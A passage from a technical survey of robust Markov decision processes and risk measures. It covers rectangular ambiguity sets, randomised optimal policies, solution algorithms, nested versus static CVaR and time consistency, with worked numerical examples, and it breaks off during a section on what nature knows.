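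Grand-Clément gives another proof with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used for finite games. The proof maps each pair of a policy and a kernel to the set of best replies to them. A fixed point is a pair whose policy and kernel are best replies to each other. Kakutani's theorem needs these sets to be convex, but the policies that are optimal from one starting state may not form a convex set. One optimal policy may prescribe a bad action in a state it never reaches, while another reaches that state and prescribes a good action there. A mixture of the two reaches the state and sometimes takes the bad action, so it is not optimal. The proof therefore allows only replies that are optimal from every starting state.

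The difficulty comes from uncertainty in the transitions. If only the rewards are uncertain, the return is a sum of the rewards, each weighted by the discounted frequency with which the policy collects it, so it is linear in them. Grand-Clément shows that stationary policies are then optimal for any compact set of rewards, rectangular or not, as long as the planner does not observe the rewards received.

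### When the best policy must randomise

For an sa-rectangular set, nature minimises each row separately. The one-step value of a randomised choice is then an average of the actions' worst-case values, and an average never exceeds its largest member. The robust Bellman equation simplifies to

v(s) = max over a of min over P(s, a) in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ],

and a deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Convexity is unnecessary in this case. Given the values of the next states, nature's worst rows are the same whatever the planner does, so it gains nothing from moving second.

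With an s-rectangular set, the worst block can depend on how the planner mixes the actions. An example from Grand-Clément's notes has γ = 1/2, a starting state s₀ and an absorbing state s₁. Action a₁ moves the process to s₁ with probability p, and action a₂ does so with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the process stays in s₀. Nature may choose any p between 0 and 1. Counting everything earned from then on, moving to s₁ is worth 1 under a₁ and 2 under a₂, while staying earns nothing.

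A planner who always takes a₁ gets 0 if p = 0, because the process never leaves s₀. A planner who always takes a₂ gets 0 if p = 1. Each deterministic stationary policy therefore guarantees nothing. Suppose instead that the planner takes a₁ with probability x at every step. The value of s₀ is then

2 [ xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p) ] / [ 1 + xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) ].

For fixed x, this ratio is monotone in p, so its minimum is at p = 0 or p = 1. It equals 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) at p = 0 and 2x/(1 + x) at p = 1. The first expression falls with x and the second rises, so the best x makes them equal. This gives x² + 2x − 2 = 0, so x = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732. The guaranteed value is 2 − 2/√3 ≈ 0.845.

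Nature's equilibrium choice in this example is also p = √3 − 1, which makes both actions worth 0.845. This choice lies strictly inside the interval, even though at least one endpoint is always a worst case for a fixed policy. Against the planner's optimal mixture, every p gives 0.845, so p = 1 is also a worst case. But if nature committed to p = 1, the planner could switch to a₁ and earn 1. A worst kernel for the optimal policy is therefore not always part of a saddle point.

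The sa-rectangular hull of this set gives each action its own probability. Nature can now choose p = 0 for a₁ and p = 1 for a₂, so neither action leaves s₀ and every policy, randomised or not, earns 0. Replacing the set with its hull makes the problem easier to solve, but removes the one fact the planner could exploit, that at least one action leaves s₀ with probability at least one half.

Convexity also matters, because without it a policy with memory can guarantee more than the best stationary policy. Suppose that nature can choose only p = 0 or p = 1. The set is still s-rectangular, and the best stationary policy still guarantees 0.845. But a planner with memory can take a₁ first and switch to a₂ if the process stays in s₀. This earns 1 if p = 1, because a₁ succeeds immediately, and 2 × 1/2 = 1 if p = 0, because a₂ succeeds one step later. The plan therefore guarantees 1, which is the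 most any policy can earn when p = 1. Allowing intermediate values of p removes this advantage, because failure of the first action no longer reveals p. At p = 0.5, for example, taking a₁ once and a₂ from then on earns only 0.833.

Grand-Clément also shows that in each state, some optimal policy mixes at most d + 1 actions, where d is the dimension of 𝒫ₛ. With one unknown parameter in a state, as here, two actions are enough, however many are available. The optimal probabilities can be irrational, as √3 − 1 is here, although all the data of this problem are integers or simple fractions. By contrast, an ordinary MDP with rational data always has an optimal policy with rational entries.

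### Value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration applies T in place of the ordinary Bellman operator. In the two-state example, only the value v of s₀ is unknown. Write u = v/2 for the discounted value of staying there. Equalising the one-step outcomes at p = 0 and p = 1 gives

x = (2 − u) / (3 − 2u) and Tv = u + x(1 − u).

The first update, from v = 0, gives x = 2/3 and a value of 2/3. The second has u = 1/3, so x = 5/7 and the value is 17/21, or about 0.810.

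As in ordinary value iteration, the error after t updates is at most γᵗ times the largest initial error. Here the bound after two updates is 0.845/4, or 0.211, and the actual error is 0.036. Since the planner does not know v⋆, a practical stopping rule uses the size of the next update. If that update changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), the values before it are within ε of v⋆. The third update raises 0.810 to 0.838, so the second value is within 0.057 of v⋆.

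A policy that is greedy with respect to values within ε of v⋆ has a worst-case value at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) below the optimum. For the policy from the third update, x = 0.728, this bound is 0.115. The policy's worst-case value is 0.843, less than 0.003 below the optimum.

Grand-Clément's bound on the number of updates needed to reach accuracy ε grows like log(1/ε)/(1 − γ). If ε = 0.1 and the first update changes no value by more than 1, the bound is 47 updates for γ = 0.9 and 691 for γ = 0.99.

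Policy iteration evaluates the current policy by solving nature's MDP, then chooses new action probabilities that attain the maximum in T. The comparison with value iteration below starts policy iteration from the policy that always takes a₁.

| Updates | Value iteration: estimated value | Policy iteration: guarantee of the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.842 |
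| 3 | 0.838 | 0.845 |

Policy iteration needs fewer rounds here, but each round requires solving a complete MDP for nature. The general bound on policy iteration's error shrinks by the same factor γ per round. In an ordinary MDP the method stops after finitely many rounds, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. In this example it never reaches the exact solution, because every round produces a rational probability and the optimal probability is irrational.

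A compromise is to evaluate each policy only approximately. Kaufman and Schaefer's robust modified policy iteration (2013) does this for sa-rectangular sets, and partial policy iteration, published by Ho and colleagues in 2021, extends the idea to s-rectangular sets.

### The cost of one update

The number of updates is nearly the same as for an ordinary MDP, so any large difference in running time comes from how long each update takes. For sa-rectangular balls, nature's problem in each row reduces to a search over one or two dual variables. An s-rectangular set requires solving a max-min problem over all the actions in a state.

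Suppose two actions lead to rewards of 0, 5 and 10. The nominal probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the first action and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the second, so the means are 5.5 and 4.5. Nature can move a total probability of 0.2 in this state, divided between the actions in any way. If the planner always takes the first action, nature moves the full 0.2 from reward 10 to reward 0 there, which lowers the mean to 3.5. If the planner tosses a fair coin, the nominal expected reward is 5. Moving 0.1 from reward 10 to reward 0 still lowers one action's mean by 1, but the planner takes that action only half the time and loses 0.5, so the coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 4.

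Solving the problem from nature's side gives the same number and suggests an algorithm. By the minimax theorem, the value is unchanged if nature moves first, and nature then minimizes the mean of the best action. Let β be a target for that mean. Lowering the first action's mean to β requires shifting (5.5 − β)/10 of probability, and lowering the second's requires shifting (4.5 − β)/10. At β = 4 these amounts are 0.15 and 0.05, which together use the whole budget, so nature can't lower the best action's mean below 4.

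Ho and colleagues build their 2026 algorithms on subproblems of this kind. Each is a projection that finds the smallest change to one row needed to bring its expected value down to a given level. The rows now interact only through the total size of these changes, and a search over the level completes the update. For a weighted 1-norm, the algorithm finds the exact solution by searching the breakpoints of a piecewise linear function, and for a weighted 2-norm, by finding the root of a system of equations. For the KL and reversed KL divergences, the solutions are approximate, with error bounds that carry over to the robust Bellman update.

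Earlier methods were slower or handled fewer distances. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used commercial software to solve a linear or conic program for every update, an approach that Ho and colleagues consider suitable mainly for small problems. A 2018 algorithm for the weighted 1-norm used the corners of a linear program and did not appear to extend to other distances. The new algorithm for that norm improves on the 2018 algorithm's time complexity by an order of magnitude. The projection approach requires a set that bounds a sum of separate, convex deviations, so it excludes ellipsoids that tie the errors of different actions together and models in which a few hidden factors determine all the transition probabilities.

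### Convex formulations

A linear program can solve an ordinary MDP by minimising the sum of the values subject to v ≥ Tv. The constraints are linear because the ordinary operator takes a maximum of linear functions. In robust policy evaluation the operator takes a minimum, so maximising the sum subject to v ≤ Nv is also a convex problem. The robust operator contains both a maximum and a minimum and is generally neither convex nor concave in v, so neither formulation directly gives a convex problem.

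Grand-Clément describes a linear program, from unpublished work with Petrik, for the sa-rectangular case where each row's set is a polytope. The program has a separate copy of the value variables for every deterministic policy. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such policies, so he calls it most likely impractical.

A formulation by Grand-Clément and Petrik also covers s-rectangular sets. It subtracts a penalty from the planner's reward, equal to 1/b times the KL divergence between the action probabilities and the uniform distribution. The Donsker–Varadhan formula turns the penalised maximum into a log-exponential average, and replacing each v(s) by e^(bv(s)) then makes the problem convex. The penalty lowers the value by at most log m / (b(1 − γ)), where m is the number of actions. With two actions and γ = 0.9, an error bound of 0.1 requires b to be about 69. The variable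 for a state with value 10 is then about e^693, which has more than 300 digits.

Ho and colleagues consider the result remarkable, even though it is not currently efficient, because it might lead to a proof that robust MDPs can be solved in polynomial time. Value iteration does not prove this, because the number of updates grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is a million for γ = 0.999999 even though this discount factor has only six decimal places. Linear programming avoids this dependence for ordinary MDPs.

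### Policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. At each step, the planner finds a worst kernel for the current policy, computes the gradient of the return under that kernel, takes a small step along it and projects the result back onto valid probabilities. These methods do not need a Bellman equation, so the planner can also use them with a non-rectangular set if it can find the worst kernel, for example by checking each kernel on a short list.

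In the two-state example, the guarantee increases with x up to x = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732 and decreases afterwards, so gradient ascent moves x toward the maximum. However, the function has a kink there, and its slope is much steeper on the far side. With a fixed step size of 0.1 and a start at x = 0.5, the successive values of x are 0.589, 0.668, 0.740 and then 0.488, because the third step passes the peak and the fourth is much larger. The planner has to use smaller steps to settle near the optimum.

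In general the worst-case return is not concave in the policy, so the method might stop at a point that is best only among its neighbours. For ordinary MDPs, a property called gradient dominance rules this out. A policy's loss relative to the optimum is at most a constant D times the largest improvement that the gradient predicts, so a policy with no predicted improvement must be optimal. If every state has a positive starting probability, one can take D = 1/((1 − γ)μ), where μ is the smallest of these probabilities.

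Several papers claimed that the robust problem has the same property for any compact ambiguity set. With exact gradients, this would give a policy within ε of the optimum in O(1/ε⁴) steps. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) refutes the claim, including a version that Kitamura had published with other co-authors. An earlier erratum had acknowledged errors in the proofs but left open whether the result was false.

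In their counterexample, the planner minimises cost. There are three states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and only two possible kernels, both deterministic. Two states have starting probability 0.45 each. The third has starting probability 0.1, and leaving it costs 1. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, which is the unavoidable cost of sometimes starting in the third state. Always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Kitamura and colleagues prove that this second policy is still a strict local minimum. If the method starts there with a small enough step size, no action probability moves by more than three times the step size.

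Gradient dominance holds for each of the two kernels on its own. With this starting distribution D is 100, so under either kernel alone a policy whose cost is 0.405 above the optimum would have a predicted improvement of at least 0.004. Gradient dominance fails for the worse of the two costs, because at the bad policy both kernels give the same cost and every small change to the policy raises the cost under at least one of them. Only a large change, to the first action everywhere, lowers both.

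Kitamura and colleagues also prove that gradient dominance holds if every policy has a unique worst kernel, which some forms of regularisation ensure, or if a robust action-value function exists, meaning a worst-case value for each state and action. sa-rectangular sets satisfy the second condition when costs are known, because nature's choice in one row does not depend on the others. For s-rectangular sets in general, the paper lists the question as open. Value iteration's convergence guarantee does cover s-rectangular sets that are compact and convex, and value iteration is also faster in theory. Halving ε multiplies the 1/ε⁴ bound by 16, but adds only about seven updates to value iteration when γ = 0.9.

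Double-loop methods use gradient steps to approximate nature's best kernel before each change to the policy. Veeravalli and colleagues prove that their version for continuous-time problems converges at a geometric rate with exact gradients. They avoid the refuted claim by assuming smoothness and limiting how much nature's kernel can differ between updates, then establish separate dominance conditions for the planner and for nature.

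If the planner cares about the long-run average reward, the discount factor is effectively 1 and the contraction proof no longer works. Veeravalli and colleagues report that Sun (2024) found a geometric convergence rate for average reward with rectangular sets and exact gradients. For non-rectangular sets, they cite a 2025 result with an iteration count of order 1/ε⁴.

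## Risk over time: when nested risk and rectangular sets coincide

The robust Bellman equation for an sa-rectangular set contains a minimum for every state and action. By the representation theorem, each minimum is a coherent risk measure of the next step's outcome. Solving such a robust MDP therefore means optimizing a nested risk measure, one applied at every step to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. A static risk measure is applied only once, to the total return, and can rank policies differently.

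### The equivalence and its proof

For each state s and action a, let φₛₐ be a coherent risk measure for rewards that depend on the next state, and let 𝒫ₛₐ be its risk envelope. The envelope may depend on s and a but not on anything earlier. The nested score of a stationary deterministic policy π solves

v(s) = φₛₐ( r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ), with a = π(s).

The representation theorem allows us to replace φₛₐ by the lowest expectation over its envelope:

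v(s) = min over P(s, a) in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ].

This is the robust evaluation equation for the sa-rectangular set with rows 𝒫ₛₐ. Maximising over a in both equations gives the robust Bellman equation. The two problems have the same operator, so they have the same values and optimal actions.

Conversely, given an sa-rectangular set with compact rows, we can define φₛₐ(X) as the lowest expectation of X over 𝒫ₛₐ. This φₛₐ is coherent, and the robust equation becomes the nested one. A row set and its closed convex hull define the same measure, so the correspondence is one to one only if we take the row sets to be closed and convex. The measure need not be law-invariant. For example, a Wasserstein ball around each row also gives a nested coherent risk measure.

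The nested score is itself a coherent risk measure of the total discounted return. Translation invariance lets us move a known reward inside the next measure, and homogeneity lets us move the factor γ inside too. The envelope of the combined measure contains every distribution over trajectories that nature can build by choosing a member of 𝒫ₛₐ after each history. In the discounted problem, the worst rows at the fixed point form a single kernel, so nature gains nothing from changing its choice over time. With a finite horizon, the worst row can depend on how many periods remain, and the equivalence then holds when nature can choose again in each period.

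### How economics and optimisation reached the same equation

The economists Epstein and Schneider (2003) came to this structure through the theory of preferences. They asked, as Bäuerle and Glauner recount, whether a model of utility over time could include aversion to ambiguity. They used the lowest expected utility over a set of beliefs, which had to be rectangular for the utility to have a recursive form. Iyengar then applied this condition to MDPs.

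In *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes*, Ruszczyński (2010) started from risk measures instead. He introduced the condition that one-step risk may depend on the past only through the current state, and derived dynamic programming equations, value iteration and policy iteration for problems that satisfy it.

Osogami proved the equivalence for particular measures by matching the two sets of Bellman equations. His simplest case is nested CVaR at level λ, which corresponds to the rows

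0 ≤ P(s′ | s, a) ≤ P⁰(s′ | s, a) / λ,

where P⁰ is the nominal kernel. He found these rows inflexible. If λ is small, nature drops the best outcomes altogether, and if λ is large, it can hardly raise the probability of the worst ones. He therefore replaced the single cap with a concave function g that rises from 0 to 1. In terms of rewards, nature may give any group of outcomes with nominal probability t a total probability of at most g(t). This corresponds to nesting a fixed mixture of CVaRs. For half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.4, g(t) is 0.5t + 0.5 min(t/0.4, 1). With rewards 0, 5 and 10 and nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the worst distribution is (0.35, 0.5, 0.15). Its expected reward is 4, the same as the mixture's score, and the best outcome keeps half of its probability.

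Shapiro's *Rectangular sets of probability measures* (2016) defines a set of distributions over whole trajectories as rectangular if the worst expected total equals the result of taking worst conditional expectations one period at a time. A set can satisfy this condition for some rewards but not others. Suppose the first of two coins is fair and the second shows heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7, whatever the first one did. If the reward is the number of heads, both calculations give 0.8. If the reward is 1 when the coins match and 0 otherwise, each of the two distributions gives 0.5, but the period-by-period calculation gives 0.3, because it uses a heads probability of 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails. Shapiro builds a rectangular set by adding all such combinations, which gives four distributions here instead of two. In general, choosing among k candidate distributions after each of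 m possible first outcomes gives kᵐ combinations.

Bäuerle and Glauner extended the theory to continuous states and actions and to unbounded costs, where it isn't obvious that nature's choices form a well-defined kernel. They proved a Bellman equation for this setting and identified ambiguity sets for which the robust problem coincides with minimising a coherent risk measure of the total cost.

### Where the policy's own randomness goes

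If a policy randomises, the planner must decide whether the risk measure also covers the choice of action. One option is to score each action separately and average the scores:

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) φₛₐ( r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ).

This matches the sa-rectangular robust MDP, where nature can change the transition probabilities but not the policy, so a deterministic policy is optimal, as before.

The other option is to apply the risk measure to the joint draw of action and next state. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between an action with a sure reward of 0 and one with a sure reward of 10, and λ = 1/2. Averaging the per-action scores gives 5. CVaR of the joint draw gives 0, because the worst-case reweighting can double the probability of the bad action. No ambiguity set of kernels reproduces this, since a kernel doesn't affect action probabilities.

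Randomising still doesn't help under CVaR or any other risk measure defined by a phi-divergence ball. The dual formula expresses the score as a maximum of terms linear in the reward distribution, so a mixture never scores more than the average of its parts. Grand-Clément points out that the same issue arises when one applies a static measure to a randomised policy. The matching ambiguity set then depends on the policy and the starting distribution, which takes it further from the usual robust MDP.

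### Two coins

A game awards one point for each head in two fair coin tosses, so the mean total is 1. At λ = 1/2, static CVaR averages the worst half of the outcomes. That half consists of the probability 1/4 of no heads and another 1/4 from the outcomes with one head, so static CVaR is 0.5. Nested CVaR evaluates one toss at a time, starting with the second. The worst half of each toss is tails, so both tosses contribute 0 and nested CVaR is 0.

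The two measures differ in what they allow nature to do. Static CVaR lets nature at most double the probability of any complete path. Grand-Clément writes this as a condition on transition probabilities that may depend on the history:

product over t of P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, …, sₜ) / P⁰(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 1/λ for every path.

Nested CVaR caps each factor at 1/λ instead, so over two steps the product can reach 4.

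| Path | Heads | Nominal | Static: second coin always tails | Static: first coin always tails | Nested: both always tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, tails | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Tails, heads | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads, heads | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected heads | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the static measure, nature can make either coin always show tails, but not both. Its choice in one period limits its choice in the other, so the static envelope is not rectangular.

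The gap widens with the horizon. For 100 coins, the mean is 50 and static CVaR at level 1/2 is about 46.0, because chance errors largely cancel, but nested CVaR is still 0. Using less caution at each step raises the nested score. With T steps, a one-step level of λ^(1/T) keeps the product of the factors at or below 1/λ, so the nested score is never below static CVaR at level λ. For two coins and λ = 1/2, the one-step level is 0.707 and the nested score is 0.586.

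The static entropic value at risk likewise gives nature one KL budget for the whole trajectory, while the nested version gives it the full budget at every step. For processes that never end, Grand-Clément's notes extend the static CVaR condition by applying the cap to the first H steps of every path, for every H.

### Nested CVaR can exceed static CVaR

Shapiro warns that nesting doesn't always make the score more cautious, although the coins may suggest it does. Suppose a machine fails in the first period with probability 0.1 and, if it survives, fails in the second with probability 0.4. It earns 1 if it survives both. The total probability of failure is 0.46, so static CVaR at level 1/2 is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08. Nested CVaR gives a machine that has survived the first period a value of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The worst half of first-period outcomes then has value 0 with probability 0.1 and value 0.2 with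 probability 0.4, so the nested score is (0.4 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.16, twice the static one.

In the static problem, nature doubles the probability of every path that ends in failure. The probability of failure in the second period, given survival in the first, then rises by a factor of 2.25, from 0.4 to 0.9. Nested CVaR does not allow this increase. The static cap allows it because nature has also lowered the probability of surviving the first period, from 0.9 to 0.8.

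Pichler and Shapiro (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Distributionally Robust Multistage Optimization*, show that conditioning the static CVaR envelope on what has happened so far and nesting the result gives a different measure from nested CVaR. Suppose a fair coin with no effect on the reward is tossed before a lottery that pays 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. At λ = 1/2, the lottery's CVaR is 0.8 after either result, and the static CVaR of the whole game is also 0.8. But the static envelope includes a distribution that gives "heads, then win" probability 0, leaves "heads, then lose" at its nominal 0.05 and puts the remaining 0.95 on tails. Under this distribution, losing is certain given heads. Another distribution in the envelope makes losing certain given tails, so the lottery's worst-case value under the conditioned set is 0 after either result.

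In general, conditioning the CVaR envelope in this way yields the worst possible outcome whenever each observed event has a nominal probability of at most 1 − λ, and most histories in a long problem are that unlikely. Shapiro also cites a result of Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian that nesting the conditioned sets gives, in a certain sense, the tightest coherent and time-consistent bound on the static score. A planner who requires a time-consistent score that never exceeds static CVaR may therefore have to accept a score close to the worst case.

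### Plans that change on the way

Time consistency means that a plan judged best now is still judged best later by the same criterion. Static CVaR lacks this property. Suppose a fair coin pays 10 on heads and ends the game. On tails, the planner chooses between a sure 1 and a bet that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. Let λ = 1/2.

Before the toss, the worst half of the outcomes is the tails branch. Static CVaR is therefore the average reward after tails, which is 1.5 with the bet and 1 without it, so the planner plans to bet. Once the coin has landed on tails, CVaR at the same level is 0 for the bet and 1 for the sure reward, so the planner now prefers the sure reward. A planner who foresees this must either find a way to commit to the bet or expect to abandon the plan.

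A nested planner chooses the sure 1 from the start and never has a reason to revise the plan, because it computes its starting score from the scores it will use later. However, the plan's static CVaR is lower, 1 instead of 1.5.

The reversal occurs because the appropriate λ changes after the coin toss. Viewed from the start, the tails branch already makes up the worst half of the outcomes, so within it the planner should maximise the mean, which is CVaR at level 1. Resetting the level to 1/2 after the toss makes the planner more cautious than it would be under the original criterion.

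### Why law invariance and time consistency conflict

Nested CVaR has a different drawback, which is that the score depends on when information arrives, even if the distribution of the total return stays the same. For example, if the return is the number of heads in two fair coin tosses, nested CVaR at level 1/2 is 0.5 when both results are revealed at once and 0 when they are revealed one after the other. A modeller can therefore change the score by dividing each period into shorter steps, without changing the distribution of the return. A record of total returns alone is also not enough to estimate the nested score.

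An example with three coins shows that almost every coherent measure has this problem. Suppose the planner scores every fair coin with the same law-invariant coherent measure, and let c be the score of a fair coin that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. By translation invariance and homogeneity, a fair coin that pays x or a larger amount y scores x + c(y − x).

Now offer a prize of 1 if most of three coins show heads, and work backwards:

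- After heads on the first coin, one more head is enough. The second coin leads to a value of 1 or c, so its score is c + c(1 − c) = 2c − c².
- After tails, both remaining coins must show heads. The second coin leads to c or 0, so its score is c².
- The first coin therefore scores c² + c(2c − 2c²) = 3c² − 2c³.

The chance of winning is exactly one half, the same as for a single coin. If the nested score depends only on the distribution of the total, then

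3c² − 2c³ = c,

whose solutions are 0, 1/2 and 1. Concavity excludes 1, because an equal mixture of a prize on heads and a prize on tails is a sure 1/2, so c can't be more than 1/2.

If c = 1/2, the nested score of any reward based on fair coins is its mean. If c = 0, a prize for at least one head in n tosses also scores 0, however large n is, so the score depends only on the worst outcome. CVaR at level 2/3 fails the test because its nested score is 0.25 for a single coin and 0.156 for the majority prize.

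Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) proved the general theorem in *Representation results for law invariant time consistent functions*. Grand-Clément summarises such results as showing that, under fairly general conditions, the only law-invariant measures that remain consistent over time are the entropic ones, with the mean and the worst outcome as limiting cases. The entropic measure is consistent because the exponential of a sum factors into one term per step. However, it isn't homogeneous, as coherence requires, so the only coherent measures among these are the mean and the worst outcome.

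Shapiro gives a version for finite trees with two successive draws, each from the same number of equally likely outcomes, with at least three per draw. An ambiguity set that is unchanged by every permutation of the complete paths can be rectangular for all rewards only if it contains just the nominal distribution or always gives the worst case. Apart from those two extremes, a ball around the nominal distribution of whole trajectories is therefore not rectangular if it treats equally likely paths alike. A ball around each row avoids the problem because the resulting set of path distributions lacks this symmetry.

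### Choosing between a stable plan and a clear score

The argument for nested risk is partly practical, because the planner can solve the problem with a Bellman equation, use a policy that depends only on the current state, and have no reason to change the plan later. A regulator or manager who reviews decisions as they occur can check them by the same criterion. Osogami mentions the complaint that the recursive definition of nested measures makes them hard to interpret. The robust interpretation answers this complaint, because a nested CVaR of 5 means that the expected return is at least 5 as long as no transition is more than 1/λ times as likely as the model assumes.

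This is a sensible guarantee if the worry is that the model may be wrong in every state at once. It is much less suitable for a planner who trusts the model but dislikes bad luck. For 100 fair coins, the nested score of 0 does not measure how the total varies, whereas the static CVaR of 46 is the average number of heads in the worst half of all games. A pension fund that answers for its final balance, or a hospital that answers for a patient's outcome over a whole course of treatment, has good reason to prefer the static score. It must then keep to its original plan even when a new calculation would produce a different one.

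The entropic measure is a compromise for undiscounted totals, since it is law-invariant and time-consistent. But its ranking depends on the scale of the rewards, so the choice of measure depends on which property the planner can most easily give up: a stable plan, a score that depends only on the total, or indifference to scale.

### Controlling static CVaR by tracking a target

A planner who chooses static CVaR can still use dynamic programming, but not on the original states alone. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) add the reward accumulated so far. They write CVaR as the largest value of z − E[max(z − total, 0)] / λ over all numbers z. For a fixed target z, the planner only has to minimise the expected amount by which the total falls below z. This is an ordinary MDP if the state also includes the remaining target y. After a reward r, y becomes y − r, or (y − r)/γ with discounting, and at the end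 the planner incurs a penalty of max(y, 0). The planner then searches over z. Since the policy and z both maximise the same expression, they can be chosen in either order.

In the earlier game, which pays 10 on heads and offers a choice between a sure reward and a bet on tails, a target of 1 makes the sure reward optimal because it leaves no shortfall, and the score is 1. With a target of 3, the sure reward falls short by 2 and the bet by 1.5 on average, so the planner bets, and the score is 3 − (0.5 × 1.5)/0.5 = 1.5. This is the highest score for any target, and the choice to bet agrees with the plan made before the toss. Once the target z is fixed, the planner has no reason to change the plan later, because the remaining target keeps the necessary information.

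The search over z needs some care because the best policy changes with z, even though the expression is concave in z for any given policy. In this game the best score rises to 1 at z = 1, stays there until z = 2 and then rises to 1.5 at z = 3. A search that climbs from zero and stops at the first plateau would miss the answer. The remaining target is also continuous, so the table of values becomes large. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have considered the method inefficient for this reason.

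### Tracking the risk level, and the error in the method

An alternative is to track the risk level instead of the target. It follows directly from the cap on paths. Suppose nature changes the probability of reaching state s from p(s) to q(s). This uses a factor of q(s)/p(s), so the later factors may multiply to at most p(s)/(λq(s)). That is the cap for CVaR at level λq(s)/p(s). Hence, for a fixed policy,

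CVaR at level λ = min over q of Σ q(s) × [ CVaR at level λq(s)/p(s) of the return from s ],

where q ranges over the distributions with q(s) ≤ p(s)/λ. Pflug and Pichler (2016) established this decomposition, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof. The planner can evaluate a policy recursively by storing a value for every state and risk level. The level always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to divide into a grid than an accumulated reward.

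Chow and colleagues (2015) also used the decomposition to find the best policy, by choosing the best action separately for each state and level. Many later algorithms adopted this step. The correct problem is to maximise over policies the minimum over q, but the method takes the minimum over q of the maximum over actions, which lets the planner choose an action after learning nature's q. The resulting value can never be too low, but Hau and colleagues prove that it can be too high, using a counterexample with only one period.

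For example, let λ = 1/2, and let a fair coin lead to state A or state B. State B pays 4. In state A the planner chooses between a sure 3 and a bet that pays 0 or 12 with equal probability. Static CVaR is 3 with the sure reward. With the bet, the worst half of the distribution consists of 0 and 4 in equal parts, so static CVaR is 2. Randomising between the two choices cannot raise static CVaR above 3, by the argument about mixtures above.

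In this example the risk level in state A equals q(A), the probability that nature gives to that state.

| q(A) | Value with the sure 3 | Value with the bet | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Minimum over all q(A) | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.33 |

The correct calculation takes the minimum of each policy's column and then the larger of the two minima, which is 3. The method of Chow and colleagues takes the larger value in each row and then the minimum, which is 3.33. No policy achieves 3.33, because the planner would have to take the bet when q(A) is above 2/3 and the sure reward when it is below, but q(A) is nature's imaginary choice and the planner never observes it. The two actions also appear equally good at the q(A) the method selects, so it may return the bet, whose true score is a third lower than the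 sure reward's. A finer grid of risk levels does not help, because the error comes from taking the maximum before the minimum.

Hau and colleagues found the error in a series of papers that assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that the order of the maximum and minimum made no difference. It affects the optimality claims for several algorithms and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suggest that it escaped notice because the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. A user can therefore still check a policy from one of these algorithms by computing its true CVaR. Methods that track accumulated rewards avoid the problem because they never exchange a maximum with a minimum.

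Hau and colleagues found that a decomposition of the entropic value at risk, published by Ni and Lai in 2022, gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. They prove a corrected version for evaluation, but it also fails for optimisation. For value at risk, however, they obtain a correct dynamic program. The planner can divide the permitted probability of falling below a threshold among the next states and look for the highest threshold that the division allows. Choosing the division and choosing the actions are then both maximisations, so their order does not matter. But value at risk is not concave, so it does not correspond to a worst-case expectation over any ambiguity set.

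## Game theorems: what nature knows and when it chooses

The flawed method for static CVaR let the planner act on information it would never have. The value of a robust MDP also depends on what nature knows and when it chooses. Nature may fix one kernel at the start or choose one at every step, and in the second case it may or may not see the planner's action first. The same ambiguity set can give very different values under these different rules.

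### Fixed and adaptive nature

A fixed nature picks one transition kernel before the process starts. This suits a robot whose simulator has slightly wrong friction. The planner then assumes that the real environment is also an MDP, with the same states and actions as the simulator but different transition probabilities (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023, *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*).

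An adaptive nature chooses again in every period, after seeing the current state. A market whose demand drifts from week to week behaves somewhat like this. When the real system has hidden variables that the simulator omits, Wang and colleagues also recommend a nature that can use the whole history. The planner can't observe those variables, so the next-state probabilities appear to depend on that history.

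Nature is even stronger if it also sees the agent's action before choosing. For example, a rival shop has this advantage if it sees today's price before setting its own.

### A policy that learns from one transition

In the three-state example, a₁ leads to the good state G with probability p and otherwise to the bad state B, and a₂ swaps the two probabilities. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the planner knows that p is 0 or 1. Reaching G on every trip has value 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74.

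A stationary policy that takes a₁ with probability x reaches G with probability x if p = 1 and with probability 1 − x if p = 0. The best choice is x = 1/2, which guarantees 2.37.

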